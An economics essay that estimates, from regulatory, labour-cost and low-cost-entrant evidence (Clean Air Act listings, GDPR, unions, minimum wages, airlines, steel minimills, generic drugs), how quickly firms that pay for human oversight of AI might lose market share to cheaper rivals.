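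Applying the slope to these cases assumes that each additional log point of cost slows growth by the same amount. The Swedish data give limited support for this. Plants changed their employment roughly in proportion to permanent changes in demand of up to two standard deviations, or about 32%, although a fall of that size reduced employment by 13% while an equal rise increased it by only 9%. The data don't show what happens to a firm whose costs have doubled.

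How long such a firm survives usually depends on how long its money lasts. A firm with annual revenue of $100, annual costs of $92 and reserves of $20 would lose $84 a year if oversight doubled its costs and it could not raise its price. It would run out of money in about three months. At the constant slope of 0.135, overseen firms with doubled costs would take 23.5 years to fall from 50% to 10% of the market, which would be possible only if almost all of them had very wide margins, patient backers or customers willing to pay far more.

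The next table compares the methods. Unless noted otherwise, it shows how long overseen firms take to fall from 50% to 10% of the market.

| Method | 10% handicap | 20% handicap | Doubled cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant slope of 0.135 | 163 years | 89 years | 23.5 years |
| Constant slope of 0.40 | 55 years | 30 years | 8 years |
| Slope of 0.135 corrected for permanence | 44 to 58 years | 24 to 32 years | 6 to 8 years |
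| Closure below a threshold | 41 years | 19 years | 2 years |
| Shrinking to a new size, 8% margin | Stops at 39% of the market | Firms fail | Firms fail |
| Fixed price, 8% margin, reserves of 20% of revenue | Money lasts 17 years | Money lasts 1.9 years | Money lasts 3 months |

For a 10% handicap, the timeline depends most on whether overseen firms keep shrinking. If they instead settle at a smaller size, the 163-year estimate no longer applies, because they are never eliminated. The next most important assumption is how close these firms are to failure. With the usual variation between firms, the threshold model gives 41 years, but if all overseen firms had 2% margins, fixed prices and modest reserves, they would fail in less than three years.

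The choice of slope and the correction for permanence each change the timeline by a factor of about three. Their effects may partly overlap, because a young firm has less reason than an old one to assume that a bad year is temporary. Offsetting advantages could matter as much, but nobody has measured them well enough to say. Correcting for survey errors would shorten the estimate from 163 years to 109. Counting a closed plant as a 100% loss of jobs, instead of the 200% that the American studies use, would lengthen it from 163 years to about 240, so these last two adjustments roughly cancel out.

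When a firm's costs double, the assumption of a constant slope matters most, because replacing it with a calculation based on profit margins shortens the estimated timeline from decades to months. Data on the firms' margins and reserves would therefore improve a forecast for a cost disadvantage this large more than a better estimate of the slope would.

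## Firms that bore regulatory costs their rivals escaped

The slopes behind these timelines come from plants that fell behind for many reasons, including bad management and old equipment. When a regulation imposes a cost on some firms but not their competitors, the firms that bear it are not necessarily worse run, so economists can see the effect of the cost itself more clearly.

### Factories under the US Clean Air Act

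Every year since 1978, the US government has listed the counties that exceed national limits for common air pollutants. In a listed county, a new factory in a polluting industry must install the cleanest equipment available, whatever it costs. Existing factories usually need to make only cheaper changes. In other counties, regulators consider cost when they set standards for large new factories, and existing factories face no equipment requirements. Two factories that make the same chemical can therefore have very different costs.

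In *Costs of Air Quality Regulation*, Becker and Henderson (2001) measured this gap for two industries whose emissions help form ozone, using manufacturing censuses from 1972 to 1992. The first two censuses came before the listings, so the researchers could allow for existing differences between counties. In industrial organic chemicals, unit costs were 17.7% higher in listed counties than elsewhere for plants less than five years old, and about 10% higher for older plants. In plastic products, the gap ranged from 4% to 11%, though these estimates are less precise. These figures exclude fines and consultants' fees, so the true gaps were probably larger.

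In a broader study, *The Effects of Environmental Regulation on the Competitiveness of U.S. Manufacturing*, Greenstone, List and Syverson (2012) found a smaller average effect. They used nearly 1.2 million yearly observations of factories from 1972 to 1993. They compared each polluting factory's productivity in years when its county was listed and years when it wasn't, and used cleaner factories in the same counties to remove the effect of local booms and slumps. Listing often had little to do with how well local firms were doing. For example, almost all of the Northeast spent some time on the ozone list, partly because pollution blew in from the Ohio Valley.

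Listing reduced polluters' productivity by 2.6% on average. That figure excludes factories that closed and includes price increases as if they were productivity gains. After correcting for both, Greenstone and colleagues put the loss at 4.8%. The effect varied widely by industry. Before these corrections, makers of organic chemicals lost about 17%, close to Becker and Henderson's figure for young plants, while makers of nonferrous metals lost 6% and pulp and paper mills gained 2.5%.

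The loss also grew over time. Among factories at least three years old, the loss from a listing was 1.7% in the same year and 3.1% including its effects over the next two years. Regulators needed time to enforce the rules, and pollution-control equipment stayed in a factory after its county came off the list.

Polluting factories in listed counties were about 0.4 percentage points more likely to close each year, compared with an average closure rate of 3.7%. This estimate is shaky because the effect of ozone listings alone is only marginally significant, and the effects of soot and sulphur dioxide listings have opposite signs. The carbon monoxide result does fit the idea that costs drive closures, since factories in counties listed for that gas became slightly more productive, an effect concentrated in oil refineries, and closed less often.

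Dividing the extra closures by the lost productivity gives an implied selection slope, which ignores any shrinkage among factories that stayed open. The next table counts each closure as a 200% loss of jobs, to match the American studies of ordinary productivity gaps. Its last column shows how long, at each slope, firms that keep human oversight and have a 10% handicap would take to fall from 50% to 10% of a market.

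| Productivity loss from listing | Implied slope | Years |
|---|---|---|
| 2.6% (factories that stayed open) | 0.30 | 72 |
| 3.3% (corrected for closures) | 0.24 | 92 |
| 4.8% (corrected for closures and prices) | 0.16 | 135 |

All three slopes fall within the range of 0.075 to 0.40 found for ordinary productivity gaps. The last row is closest to the oversight handicap, because that handicap is a difference in cost. The middle row is easier to compare with the earlier studies, because they also treated a high price as high productivity. Counting a closure as a 100% loss of jobs would halve each slope and double the years.

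Closures alone contributed a slope of about 0.11 in the data of Foster, Grim and Haltiwanger, so the slopes of 0.16 and 0.24 are about 1.5 to 2.1 times as steep. This may be because the cost of regulation lasted longer than an ordinary productivity gap. About 10% of listed counties came off the list each year, so a factory could expect roughly 90% of the cost to remain a year later. With the previous section's discount factor of 0.9, the total expected cost is 1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.9), or 5.3 times the first year's cost. For an ordinary gap, the discounted total is 2.7 to 3.6 times the first year's cost. If firms respond in proportion to the total, regulation should produce a slope 1.5 to 1.9 times as steep, close to the 1.5 to 2.1 calculated from closures.

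This agreement could be luck, because the closure estimate is so imprecise, but it gives some support to the correction for permanence. By the same reasoning, a permanent cost would have a slope of 0.31 to 0.45, and firms that keep human oversight at a 10% handicap would fall from 50% to 10% of the market in about 50 to 70 years.

### Old plants that survived and new plants that companies did not build

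In some industries, plants with higher costs survived better. *Effects of Air Quality Regulation on Decisions of Firms in Polluting Industries* (Becker and Henderson, 1997) covers makers of organic chemicals, plastics, metal containers and wooden furniture from 1963 to 1992. Before regulation, plants in the counties that later failed the ozone standard survived about as well as plants elsewhere. After regulation, the plants in those counties survived better, even though older chemical plants there had costs about 10% higher than similar plants in counties that met the standard. An estimate of the effect of costs on survival based on these closures would therefore have the wrong sign, with higher costs appearing to help plants survive.

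Becker and Henderson explain that the strictest rules applied only to new plants. A company that closed an old plant would have had to meet a much higher standard to replace it, and any newcomer to the county faced the same standard. Old plants also had long experience dealing with local regulators.

Greenstone and colleagues may have found more closures because they covered more industries and compared each factory with itself over time. In any case, a company that keeps human oversight of AI lacks the kind of protection that old chemical plants had. A newcomer without reviewers would have lower costs than Alder, the claims company with reviewers, so the plants' survival is poor evidence that Alder could outlast such a rival.

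Regulation had a much larger effect on where companies built new plants. Becker and Henderson, in *Effects of air quality regulations on polluting industries*, estimate that listing reduced the number of new plants in these industries by 26% to 45%. Suppose listed counties start with half of an industry's plants, and nothing changes except the number of new plants there. If that number falls by 45%, the total number of plants in those counties eventually falls by 45% too, leaving them with about 35% of the industry's plants. With a 26% fall, they keep about 43%. If 7% of plants close each year, half of the adjustment takes about ten years.

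The share of polluting industries' output made in listed counties also fell slowly, from more than 65% in 1978 to about 55% in 1993. If regulation had caused the whole decline, a 4.8% cost disadvantage would imply a slope of about 0.57, steeper than any estimate from ordinary productivity gaps. But the number of listed counties fell over the same period, so much of the decline may have come from counties leaving the list.

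The gap between regulated and unregulated plants may also have narrowed over time. Becker and Henderson (2001) point out that demand from listed counties encouraged suppliers to develop cleaner equipment, and that some older, dirtier equipment may no longer have been sold anywhere. Plants in clean counties could then have to buy cleaner equipment that no regulator required.

Makers of ready-mixed concrete passed most of the cost of regulation on to their customers. Concrete is expensive to transport, so a plant competes mainly with nearby plants, which usually face the same rules and bear similar costs. Greenstone and colleagues estimate that concrete plants in listed counties charged 2.7% more and produced 3.3% less from the same inputs, though the 3.3% figure is imprecise.

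### Fixed and per-unit costs

A large factory needs more pollution equipment than a small one, and more people to run it. If these costs grow in proportion to output, they are per-unit costs, and the percentage handicap is the same for firms of every size. A fixed cost, such as a lawyer's review of a privacy policy, does not depend on how much a firm sells. A fixed cost of $100,000 a year adds 10% to the costs of a firm that otherwise spends $1 million, but only 0.1% to those of a firm that otherwise spends $100 million.

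A firm whose profit margin was *m* before the new cost can pay a fixed cost *F* out of profit only if its revenue is at least *F*/*m*. At a margin of 8%, a cost of $100,000 requires revenue of $1.25 million. At 2%, it requires $5 million. Firms below this size lose money and eventually close. Larger firms lose some profit but keep their prices and customers.

A per-unit cost drives customers away from large firms as well as small ones. In the earlier demand model, a firm could lose about a third of its revenue this way without closing. A fixed cost, by contrast, can close a large share of the firms in a market while causing few customers to switch firms, because the firms that close are small.

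Fixed costs can also change how firms invest. Officials and plant managers in Rhode Island told Becker and Henderson that negotiating permits for new equipment at a major plant could take almost weekly meetings for two years. Companies in listed counties responded by building more at the start instead of expanding in stages. Their new plants began 25% to 70% larger than new plants elsewhere, measured by sales or employment, but the difference had disappeared after ten years.

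Uneven enforcement can shift the burden back to large firms. Regulators with few staff concentrated on the biggest polluters and inspected smaller plants once or twice a decade, if at all. The plants of companies with several sites were typically ten times as large as those of single-plant firms, so they came under regulation first. In some industries, production shifted permanently towards the single-plant firms.

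### Apps under Europe's privacy law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018. Much of its cost to app developers was fixed. Developers had to update privacy policies, appoint data protection officers, and let users see, correct and delete their data. The law could also reduce revenue per user, because developers now needed consent to use personal data for targeted advertising.

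*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps on Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About 100,000 apps had been disappearing each quarter, but 600,000 disappeared in the quarter when the GDPR took effect. Within a year, the number of available apps fell by about a third from its peak of 2.8 million.

The apps that left accounted for only about 3.3% of all app use. A fixed compliance cost should produce this pattern, since an app with few users cannot earn enough to cover it. The small share also shows that a count of closures can be a misleading measure of lost market share. The study does not measure compliance costs as a share of each app's total costs, so its results cannot be used to calculate a selection slope.

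The law applied to any developer who handled the data of people in the EU, wherever the developer was based, so Janßen and colleagues had no unaffected group for comparison. In the year after it took effect, 42.1% of apps from EU developers disappeared. For developers in six countries outside the EU, including India, Japan and Israel, the share ranged from 37.7% to 50%. These similar rates could mean that the law affected developers almost everywhere or that something else caused the apps to disappear.

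Kollnig and Binns (2022), in *Response*, argue that Google removed many of the apps itself while clearing out those that developers had not updated, in the first purge of this scale since its store opened ten years earlier. The timing fits their explanation better. Google's store lost more than 116,000 apps in one day in late March 2018, almost two months before the law took effect, and another half a million by the end of April. The number of apps in Apple's store barely changed between the first and second quarters of the year.

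Janßen and colleagues had concluded that the relevant changes to Google's policies came too early or too late to explain the spike. They also found that 29.7% of apps that requested sensitive data left within a quarter, compared with 15.6% of those that did not. But according to Kollnig and Binns, Google was also removing apps that collected sensitive data without a privacy policy, so either explanation could produce this difference.

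In a survey of 650 German developers, which covered only those still in business in 2019, one in seven had withdrawn an app because of GDPR's new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. GDPR therefore probably explains some of the lost apps, but the data cannot separate them from the apps Google removed.

The evidence on new apps is stronger. After allowing for delays in detecting new apps, Janßen and colleagues estimate that entry to Google's store fell by 47%. By late 2018, entry to Apple's store had also fallen by about half, which a clean-up by Google cannot explain. Entry began to fall before the law took effect, which is consistent with developers planning ahead.

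The apps that were never launched mattered more to users than the ones that left, because developers cannot reliably predict which apps will succeed. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40%, and newly launched apps' share of all app use fell by 45%. Janßen and colleagues use a model of demand to estimate that total app use would eventually be about 31% lower than without GDPR. That estimate attributes the whole fall in entry to GDPR and assumes that the missing apps would have been as popular, on average, as the others.

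Early effects of a new cost can also fade. Websites used fewer suppliers of tracking and other technology after GDPR took effect, but only temporarily, according to research that Janßen and colleagues cite by Johnson and others, and by Batikas and others.

If human oversight has a large fixed cost, start-ups will find it hardest to afford. Alder's oversight costs $1 million a year after savings. If that cost were fixed, a start-up that settled 100,000 claims a year at the same basic cost of $10 each would spend twice as much as a rival of the same size without oversight. The start-up might never open, so closure statistics would not count it.

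## Firms whose labour costs rose above their rivals'

Human oversight raises a company's labour costs, as a new trade union or a higher minimum wage can, whereas pollution rules mostly raise a factory's equipment costs. These labour costs recur every year, and rivals may not share them. American workers usually vote on a union one workplace at a time, so a factory can have a union when its competitors, and even its owner's other factories, do not. A minimum wage costs the most for firms with many low-paid workers, and competitors abroad do not have to pay it.

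These cases only partly resemble human oversight of AI, because the firms could not simply drop the added cost. The law requires a firm to bargain with a certified union and pay at least the minimum wage, whereas a firm can dismiss the people who review its AI whenever it likes.

### Union elections decided by a few votes

When enough workers at an American workplace ask for a union, the federal National Labor Relations Board holds a secret ballot. If more than half of the votes favour the union, the employer has to bargain with it, although the two sides need not reach an agreement. Comparing all unionized workplaces with all others would be misleading, because unions may organize at profitable firms that would have survived anyway, or win votes at badly managed ones that were already in trouble.

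*The Impact of Unionization on Establishment Closure* (DiNardo and Lee, 2002) compares workplaces where a union barely won the vote to represent workers with workplaces where it barely lost. If nobody can predict the exact vote count, chance decides which side of the line a workplace falls on, so any later difference between the two groups is the effect of the union. The paper uses data on more than 27,000 workplaces and finds that unionization had little or no effect on their survival over periods of 1 to 18 years.

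In a later version from 2004, *Economic Impacts of New Unionization on Private Sector Employers*, DiNardo and Lee estimate that a union victory reduced a workplace's chance of survival by 1.2 percentage points, compared with an overall survival rate of about 40% over an average of eight years. The standard error was 1.4 points, so the true effect could plausibly be anything from a fall of 4 points to a rise of 1.6. In separate census data on factories, the estimated fall was 2.6 points, with a standard error of 2.9.

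These estimates are too imprecise to rule out selection at the speeds economists have measured elsewhere. Foster, Grim and Haltiwanger estimate that a 10% cost disadvantage causes about 5 extra closures a year per 1,000 plants owned by mature firms. Over eight years, that would reduce survival by 2 or 3 percentage points, well within both margins of error.

Close union elections were also less random than they looked. Frandsen (2017), in *Party Bias in Union Representation Elections*, found signs of manipulation that favoured employers when Republicans controlled the labour board and favoured unions at other times. Either side can challenge individual ballots, which matters most when one vote decides the result. Frandsen (2021), in *The Surprising Impacts of Unionization*, allowed for possible manipulation and found that unionization substantially reduced payroll, employment and survival.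 Wang and Young (2024), in *Unionization, Employer Opposition, and Establishment Closure*, report that Frandsen found a fall in survival of 8 to 10 percentage points over five years, but advised caution about treating it as an effect of the union.

Wang and Young used about 19,000 elections from 1981 to 2005 in which the union received between 20% and 80% of the vote, rather than relying on the closest results. They compared wins with losses at workplaces of similar size, age, pay and industry. The two groups had been growing at about the same rate before the elections. They also compared workplaces where the union lost narrowly with workplaces where it lost heavily. Survival rates were similar, which suggests that votes did not reflect a workplace's prospects.

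About 82% of workplaces survived for five years, and a union victory reduced this by 4 percentage points. Employment also fell, with closures accounting for about two-thirds of the fall. The effect was largest in manufacturing and other industrial sectors. Wang and Young found no clear effect on survival after ten years in services, which would include a claims company like Alder, and could rule out a fall of more than 4 percentage points.

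Part of the disagreement with DiNardo and Lee probably comes from how each pair identified closures. Wang and Young used census records that follow each workplace through changes of ownership. DiNardo and Lee's main data came from a company that compiled telephone listings, and they counted a workplace as closed if the company could not match its name and address. They argued that matching errors should be equally common among narrow wins and narrow losses, but even then the errors would shrink the measured gap. If the company had found only 60% of the workplaces that were still open, a true gap of 4 points would have appeared as 2.4.

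Narrow victories may also produce weaker unions. Wang and Young report that the median wait for certification was 118 days for unions that won 51% of the vote and 11 days for those that won 60%. More than 12% of the narrowest winners faced a vote to remove them within five years, compared with less than 5% of other winners. In DiNardo and Lee's data, however, narrow winners were as likely as clear winners to secure a contract.

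### Whether unions raised wages

Unionised firms are evidence of how competition treats high-cost firms only if their costs actually rose. In surveys of workers, union members earn roughly 10% to 20% more than similar non-members. At a firm whose payroll is 30% of its costs, a 15% rise in pay would raise total costs by 4.5%, which is close to the range that matters for oversight.

But newly formed unions seem to have won much less. DiNardo and Lee found wage effects close to zero and ruled out a 2% rise for up to seven years after the union election. For the same firm, a 2% rise would add 0.6% to total costs. Frandsen followed individual workers and also found small effects on their earnings. The surveys include unions formed before the 1980s, when organized workers had more bargaining power, and some unionized workplaces might have paid well without a union.

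Unions can raise costs without raising wages. Wang and Young cite research by Knepper that found no rise in average wages but very large increases in benefits across the whole firm. They also cite Lee and Mas, who found that share prices fell after clear union victories but not after narrow ones, so investors may have expected costs that don't appear in wage data.

Even so, higher costs alone probably don't explain so many closures. At the rate measured by Foster, Grim and Haltiwanger, a 4-point fall in survival over five years would require a cost disadvantage of about 20%. If payroll is 30% of costs, pay would have to rise by two-thirds to create that disadvantage. If plants respond three times as strongly to a permanent cost, as the earlier correction for permanence suggests, pay would still have to rise by more than a fifth.

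### Moving work and opposing the union

Some owners closed a unionized workplace but kept its business. Between 2011 and 2021, Boeing moved all production of its 787 aircraft from a unionized plant in Washington state to a non-union plant in South Carolina. Wang and Young found that a union victory reduced the ten-year survival rate of manufacturing plants by 12 percentage points if the owner had other sites. At single-site firms the drop was 3 points, with a standard error of 2.9, so there may have been no effect.

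They also found that after a union won at one plant, the owner's other plants in the same industry grew about 4% more over the next two to four years than similar plants whose owners had defeated a union. By the fifth year the difference was no longer statistically significant. Some of the jobs lost at unionized plants therefore probably moved to other plants owned by the same company.

Other owners seem to have objected to the union itself. The owner of the news website Gothamist said during its staff's union campaign that whoever paid for everything should make the decisions, then shut the site down in 2017, a week after they unionized. *No Holds Barred* (2009), a report on employers' tactics, found that employers threatened to close the plant in 57% of union elections.

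Wang and Young used two indirect measures of employers' opposition to unions. Among manufacturers with several sites, ten-year survival after a union victory fell by 20 percentage points if the company had no other unionized site and by 9 points if it had one. Plants where the election took longest to arrange, often because employers raised objections, also closed more often after a union victory. These employers may have correctly expected the union to be expensive, so the results do not prove that dislike of unions caused the closures.

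If higher costs had been the main cause, survival should have fallen most among the least productive plants, which were already closest to failure. Five-year survival fell by 6.6 percentage points among the least productive third and 4.1 points among the most productive third, but chance could easily explain the difference.

A company that chooses to employ people to review AI is unlikely to close out of hostility to them, so the results for single-site firms are probably the better guide to Alder's prospects. A 3-point fall over ten years is about what a 10% handicap would cause at the rate Foster, Grim and Haltiwanger measured, and a 5% handicap would cause about half that. The margin of error is too wide for the match to count as confirmation.

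A group that owns one company with human oversight of its AI and another without it can move work from the first to the second. Wang and Young point out that a small cost difference can lead to many closures if moving production is cheap. Boeing had to move an assembly line, but an insurance group might only have to send its claims to another subsidiary's software. A saving of 5% could be enough to justify that, even if both subsidiaries were profitable.

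### Minimum wages that owners or customers paid for

Minimum wages are better evidence on cost because they clearly raised pay. *Minimum wages and firm profitability* (Draca, Machin and Van Reenen) studied Britain's introduction of a national minimum wage in 1999 by comparing firms according to what they had paid before. The minimum wage raised pay and significantly reduced profits, especially in industries where firms had more power over their prices. The results fit a simple model in which each extra pound of wages comes out of profit.

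A firm that paid for oversight in this way could keep its prices and customers, so the cost would not show in its market share. At a profit margin of 8%, a 5% handicap would take more than half of the profit and a 10% handicap would take all of it.

A much larger test comes from Hungary, where the government raised the monthly minimum wage from 25,500 forints in 2000 to 50,000 in 2002. Unions had asked for a rise of 13%. In *Who Pays for the Minimum Wage?*, Harasztosi and Lindner (2019) measured each firm's exposure by the share of its workers who had earned less than the new minimum, and compared firms where all of them had with firms where none had.

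Average wages rose by 54% more at the fully exposed firms, and after four years their employment was 10% lower. Materials made up about 74% of an average Hungarian firm's costs and capital about 8%, which leaves roughly 18% for labour. If employment had stayed the same, a 54% wage rise would add about 10% to total costs. With 10% fewer workers, payroll would be 39% higher and total costs about 7% higher, not counting the extra equipment these firms bought. These estimates are rough because fully exposed firms may have spent more than average on labour, but they are in the same range as a 5% to 10% oversight handicap.

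Customers paid about 75% of the extra labour cost through higher spending, and owners paid about 25% through lower profits. The owners' share was around 2% of total costs. A typical American trucking company could absorb that, but it would remove most or all of a typical grocer's profit.

The lost jobs are a poor measure of lost market share, because the exposed firms' revenue rose relative to other firms'. They charged more and lost few customers. Treating a 10% fall in jobs over four years as a fall in market share would imply a selection slope of 0.3 to 0.4, among the steepest in the American factory data. The exposed firms employed fewer people partly because they replaced workers with machines. Firms with expensive AI reviewers would have a similar reason to automate some of the reviewing.

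Less productive firms may have had more trouble. Wang and Young cite research by Dustmann and colleagues which found that a minimum wage reduces survival most among these firms. A real cost should produce this pattern, which was missing from the union closures.

### Exporters and the speed of lost sales

Firms that sold only to local customers competed mostly with others that also had to pay the Hungarian wage rise, while exporters had foreign rivals that did not. Harasztosi and Lindner found that exporters and manufacturers raised their revenue less and cut more jobs than firms in industries sheltered from foreign competition.

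They estimated that the average firm's elasticity of demand was 0.11, so a 10% price rise reduced its sales volume by about 1%. For exporters, the elasticity was 3.64. They also cite Ruhl's estimates of how readily buyers switch between products from different countries, an elasticity of about 1.4 in the short run and 6.2 in the long run.

The table applies these figures to firms that raise their prices by the full amount of a 5% or 10% handicap.

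| Market | Elasticity | Units lost at 5% | Units lost at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average Hungarian firm, cost mostly shared | 0.11 | 0.5% | 1% |
| International trade, short run | 1.4 | 7% | 12% |
| Hungarian exporters | 3.64 | 16% | 29% |
| International trade, long run | 6.2 | 26% | 45% |

Suppose overseen firms begin with half of a market and their rivals' revenue does not change. At the Hungarian exporters' elasticity, a 10% price rise would reduce the overseen firms' share of revenue to about 44%, and a 5% rise to about 47%. That elasticity covers roughly the first four years after the wage rise. Over the same period, the constant slope of 0.135 would leave firms with a 10% handicap at about 49%, so customers may leave faster than the American factory data suggest.

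At the long-run elasticity, the overseen firms' share would settle at about 38% with a 10% handicap and 44% with a 5% handicap. Their losses could be greater if customers saw little difference between their products and their rivals'. A German buyer may have reasons to prefer a particular Hungarian machine, but customers may have less reason to prefer Alder or Birch, because both firms settle the same claims with the same AI system.

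## How fast low-cost entrants displaced established firms

Retail chains, budget airlines and small steel mills all took business from established firms with higher costs. Their histories give a more direct view of what a cheaper rival does to market share than factory surveys or studies of regulation. To compare them with the factory data, we can rearrange the earlier timeline formula and solve for the slope:

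implied slope = fall in established firms' log share odds ÷ (years × cost gap in log points)

This attributes the whole shift to the cost gap. If customers also moved because the newcomer was more convenient, the slope overstates the effect of cost.

### Independent shops and retail chains

Single-store firms made half of all retail sales in the United States in 1977 and a third in 2007, and their share of retail jobs fell by the same amount, according to research summarized by Decker and colleagues. Large national chains accounted for almost all of the change, and they were about 35% more productive than single-store firms.

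The independents' share odds fell from 1 to 1/2 over 30 years, so their log odds fell by 0.69, or 0.023 a year. Dividing that annual rate by 0.30 gives a slope of about 0.08, near the bottom of the range for American factories. At that slope, firms with a 10% oversight handicap would take about 285 years to fall from 50% to 10% of a market.

Independents had been losing market share at a similar pace long before 1977. Single-location firms' share of retail sales fell from 70.4% in 1948 to 60.2% in 1967, or 0.024 a year in log odds. It fell faster, by about 0.04 a year, from 1967 to 1977.

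As with the earlier estimates for services, the slope is too low if the productivity gap measures sales per worker rather than total cost. If the chains' advantage in total cost was only 0.10 log points, the slope would be 0.23. But chains can negotiate lower prices from suppliers, which would widen the cost gap and reduce the slope.

*The Evolution of National Retail Chains* (2015) finds that people kept opening independent shops at a high rate throughout the 30 years of their decline, but that these shops closed much more often than the chains' stores did. High-cost firms can therefore keep a sizeable share of a market for decades if enough people keep starting new ones. Companies that keep human oversight of AI might last as a group in the same way, even if most of them failed.

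Few shops seem to have caught up with the chains by improving. Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan found that virtually all of the productivity growth in American retail during the 1990s came from productive new stores replacing much less productive ones that closed. In manufacturing, however, most productivity growth came from improvements within existing firms. A single shop cannot easily build a national distribution network, but Alder, the claims company with reviewers, can match its rival's costs by dismissing them.

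The chains also took time to build. In general merchandise, most of their growth came from firms that gradually expanded nationwide. In clothing, firms that quickly became national chains accounted for a much larger share of growth.

### Low-cost airlines

Until 1978, a federal board controlled the fares and routes of US airlines. A few low-cost airlines avoided its rules by flying within a single state. After Congress removed the controls, these airlines and many new ones could compete anywhere in the country.

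Low-cost airlines had a large cost advantage over the older airlines, usually called legacy carriers. Borenstein (2011), in *On the Persistent Financial Losses of U.S. Airlines*, compared the cost of flying one seat one mile, adjusted for flight length. Legacy carriers' costs were 30% to 60% higher than those of low-cost airlines for nearly all of three decades. In the 2000s the gap averaged about 40% (0.34 log points).

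Even so, low-cost airlines carried only 7.0% of domestic passengers in 1990, twelve years after deregulation. *Low Cost Carrier Growth in the U.S. Airline Industry* (Ito and Lee, 2003) reports that the low-cost airlines' share rose to 23.7% by the first half of 2002. Over that period, the log odds of all other airlines fell by 0.118 a year, which implies a slope of 0.35 if the cost gap was 40%, 0.45 if it was 30%, and 0.25 if it was 60%.

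The slope is much lower over a longer period. ITIF (2025), a technology policy think tank, puts the legacy carriers' share of passengers at 85% in 1990, 73% in 2000 and 52% in 2024. With the same 40% gap, the implied slope is 0.14 for the whole period, falling from 0.22 in the 1990s to 0.11 after 2000. The passenger shares come from a consulting firm that typically works for airlines, and they count more airlines as discount carriers than Ito and Lee did. The slopes also depend on the assumption that the gap stayed at 40% after 2009, when Borenstein's data end.

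National figures don't show how quickly a legacy carrier could lose a single route. United had about 90% of the passengers between Sacramento and Portland until Southwest, the largest low-cost airline, started flying there in 1994. United soon gave up its nonstop flights. Ito and Lee call this an extreme example, but they also cite research finding that fares fell by an average of 54% on routes that Southwest entered between 1990 and 1998.

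Low-cost airlines took years to spread. In 1990, they flew nonstop on only 78 of the 1,000 busiest domestic routes, and by mid-2002 they flew on 411. Expansion was slow because they needed aircraft and crews, and they chose routes with enough passengers to fill direct flights. If Birch, the claims company without reviewers, could serve the whole country at once, the speed of change on a single route would be a better guide to Alder's future than the national average.

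Legacy carriers also had ways to keep passengers. Borenstein points to frequent-flyer schemes and corporate discounts, which reward customers for staying with one airline across many routes, and to agreements with airports that kept gates and landing slots from newcomers. Some legacy carriers bought their competitors. In the late 1980s, US Airways took over the low-cost airline PSA, and American took over Air California.

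Much of the remaining pressure fell on profits. The premium legacy carriers could charge over low-cost airlines shrank by more than 60% in 20 years, but their costs stayed far higher. US airlines as a whole lost $54 billion on domestic flights between 2000 and 2009, in 2009 dollars, and their shareholders' equity fell from $40 billion to $10 billion. Weak demand after the September 2001 attacks caused part of these losses. Yet the industry's fleet shrank by only 1.7% a year from the end of 2001 to the end of 2008. Market share can therefore fall slowly while investors lose most of their money. A firm that keeps human oversight of AI would decline faster if its investors were less patient.

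A disaster at one low-cost airline set the others back only briefly. In May 1996 a ValuJet plane crashed, and regulators and journalists began examining low-cost airlines more closely. The airlines' combined share fell from 19.0% in 1996 to 18.2% in 1997, the only fall between 1990 and 2002, and by 1999 it had passed its earlier level. If customers reacted similarly to a serious failure at an AI company without human oversight, firms that kept oversight would gain only a short reprieve.

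### Minimills and integrated steelworks

An integrated steelworks makes iron from ore in a blast furnace and then turns the iron into steel. A minimill melts scrap steel in an electric furnace, so it can operate profitably at a much smaller size. *Reallocation and Technology* (Collard-Wexler and De Loecker, 2013) followed American plants of both kinds from 1963 to 2002. After correcting for differences in the prices each plant paid and received, it found that minimills were 7.5% more productive on average.

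Minimills made 24% of the country's hot-rolled steel bars in 1977, 40% in 1982 and 81% in 2002. The log odds of the integrated works' share fell by an average of 0.104 a year over those 25 years. Dividing this rate by a gap of 0.075 log points gives a slope of 1.4, more than three times the steepest slope in the factory data.

The true cost gap was probably larger than 7.5%. In 1982, after energy prices soared, integrated works paid almost 20% more than minimills for their inputs, mainly because they used more energy-intensive materials. If materials made up about two-thirds of their costs, this would raise the total gap to about 0.20 log points and reduce the slope to about 0.5. The 20% figure comes from the worst part of the energy crisis, so the slope for the whole period probably lies between 0.5 and 1.4.

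Steel bars are standard goods, so builders have little reason to care which furnace made them. Sheet steel must be of higher quality, and minimills could not make it until engineers improved the electric furnace in the 1980s. They still produced only 15% of hot-rolled sheet in 1997. By 2002 they had about half of the whole steel market, more than 40 years after the first commercial minimill opened. AI without human oversight may similarly take over routine insurance claims long before customers trust it with complicated ones.

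Owners could not convert an integrated works into a minimill, but they could keep running blast furnaces they had already paid for as long as revenue covered operating costs. Many integrated works eventually closed, and only about a third of all steel plants open in 1963 were still open in 2002. A plant that made only sheet was about 31 percentage points more likely to survive than one that made only bars. By 2002 the remaining integrated works were on average as productive as minimills, largely because the weakest had closed.

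Companies that owned both kinds of plant made up about 9% of steel firms but produced 43% of the industry's output, so part of the shift to minimills may have come from companies moving work between their own plants.

The integrated works lost sales to minimills, but the market itself was also shrinking. American steel shipments, adjusted for inflation, fell by 35% between 1972 and 2002. Because a firm's sales equal the size of the market times its share, we can separate the two causes by adding logarithms. Suppose the market for bars also shrank by 35% while the integrated works' share fell from 76% to 19%:

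- The smaller market reduces log sales by 0.43.
- The smaller share reduces log sales by 1.39.
- Together they reduce log sales by 1.82, which means that sales fall by 84%.

On these assumptions, lower-cost domestic rivals account for about three-quarters of the decline in log sales, and the smaller market accounts for the rest. A forecast based on the total decline in sales would therefore exaggerate the effect of the cost gap. A forecast based on employment would be even more misleading, because the industry lost 80% of its workers over the 30 years, partly because it needed far fewer people to make each ton of steel.

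### Generic drugs, ride-hailing and index funds

Generic drugs replace brand-name pills much faster than minimills replaced steelworks. When a patent expires in the United States, several manufacturers may be ready to sell copies. Regulators will already have checked that each copy delivers the same drug to the body in the same way. Pharmacists can usually substitute the copy without asking the doctor, and insurers often charge more to patients who insist on the brand.

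Under these conditions, copies that cost a fifth as much as the brand might go from 10% to 80% of a pill's prescriptions in a year. These round numbers are illustrative, but such a rapid change is not unusual for a popular American pill. Dividing the 3.6 fall in the brand's log odds by the price gap of 1.6 log points gives a slope of about 2.2. Birch could win customers from Alder this quickly if a trusted body certified that both companies' decisions were equally good and a few large insurers chose which company to use.

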